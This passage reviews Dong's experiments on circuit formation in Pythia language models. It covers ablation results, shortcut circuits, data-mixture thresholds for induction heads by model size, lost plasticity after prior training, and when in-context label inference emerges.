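Dong provides limited evidence that partial circuits are useless. Across seven abilities in Pythia models, disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, while disabling a random other head left all of it. But Dong identified the parts by how much damage disabling them caused, so this selection partly explains the severe damage. The result also concerns finished circuits, which may need all their parts even if those parts formed one at a time.

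Dong also reports failures. In a task that required adding several earlier tokens, networks learned a shortcut with only two parts whenever the intended circuit had three or more. Waiting times stopped growing with the number of parts, and Dong withdrew the estimates of β based on those runs. Dong also withdrew a prediction about how quickly attention heads become specialized for other functions.

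The theory includes model size. When Dong mixed repeated sequences into ordinary text, a model with 70 million parameters formed induction heads only if the repeated sequences made up more than about 27% of the mixture. The minimum fell to about 20% and then 17% in two larger models. At 22%, the smallest model would therefore lack an ability that depends on induction heads, while the larger two would have it. But this trend comes from only three model sizes. According to the theory, neither more training nor larger batches can make up for too little relevant text. Yet plain text alone produces induction heads in normal pretraining and did not in Dong's small-batch runs. Dong acknowledges that the experiments used far less text than pretraining does, and treats the measured values as specific to that setting.

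Larger models also remained able to form induction heads for longer. After about 3,200 steps on other text, the 70-million-parameter model could no longer form one when Dong introduced the repeated sequences, but the 410-million-parameter model still could after 8,000 steps. During those earlier steps, the smaller model's loss on ordinary text kept falling smoothly, with no sign of the lost ability. Resetting only the weights that determine attention patterns restored the ability in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on restored it in none.

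The task closest to an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense requires the model to infer labels from examples in its input. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model never learned it. The 160-million-parameter model learned it after about 12,400 training steps, and the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters after about 3,900. Dong attributes the smallest model's failure to a lack of capacity, but measured this limit from the finished models rather than predicting it from the rate law.
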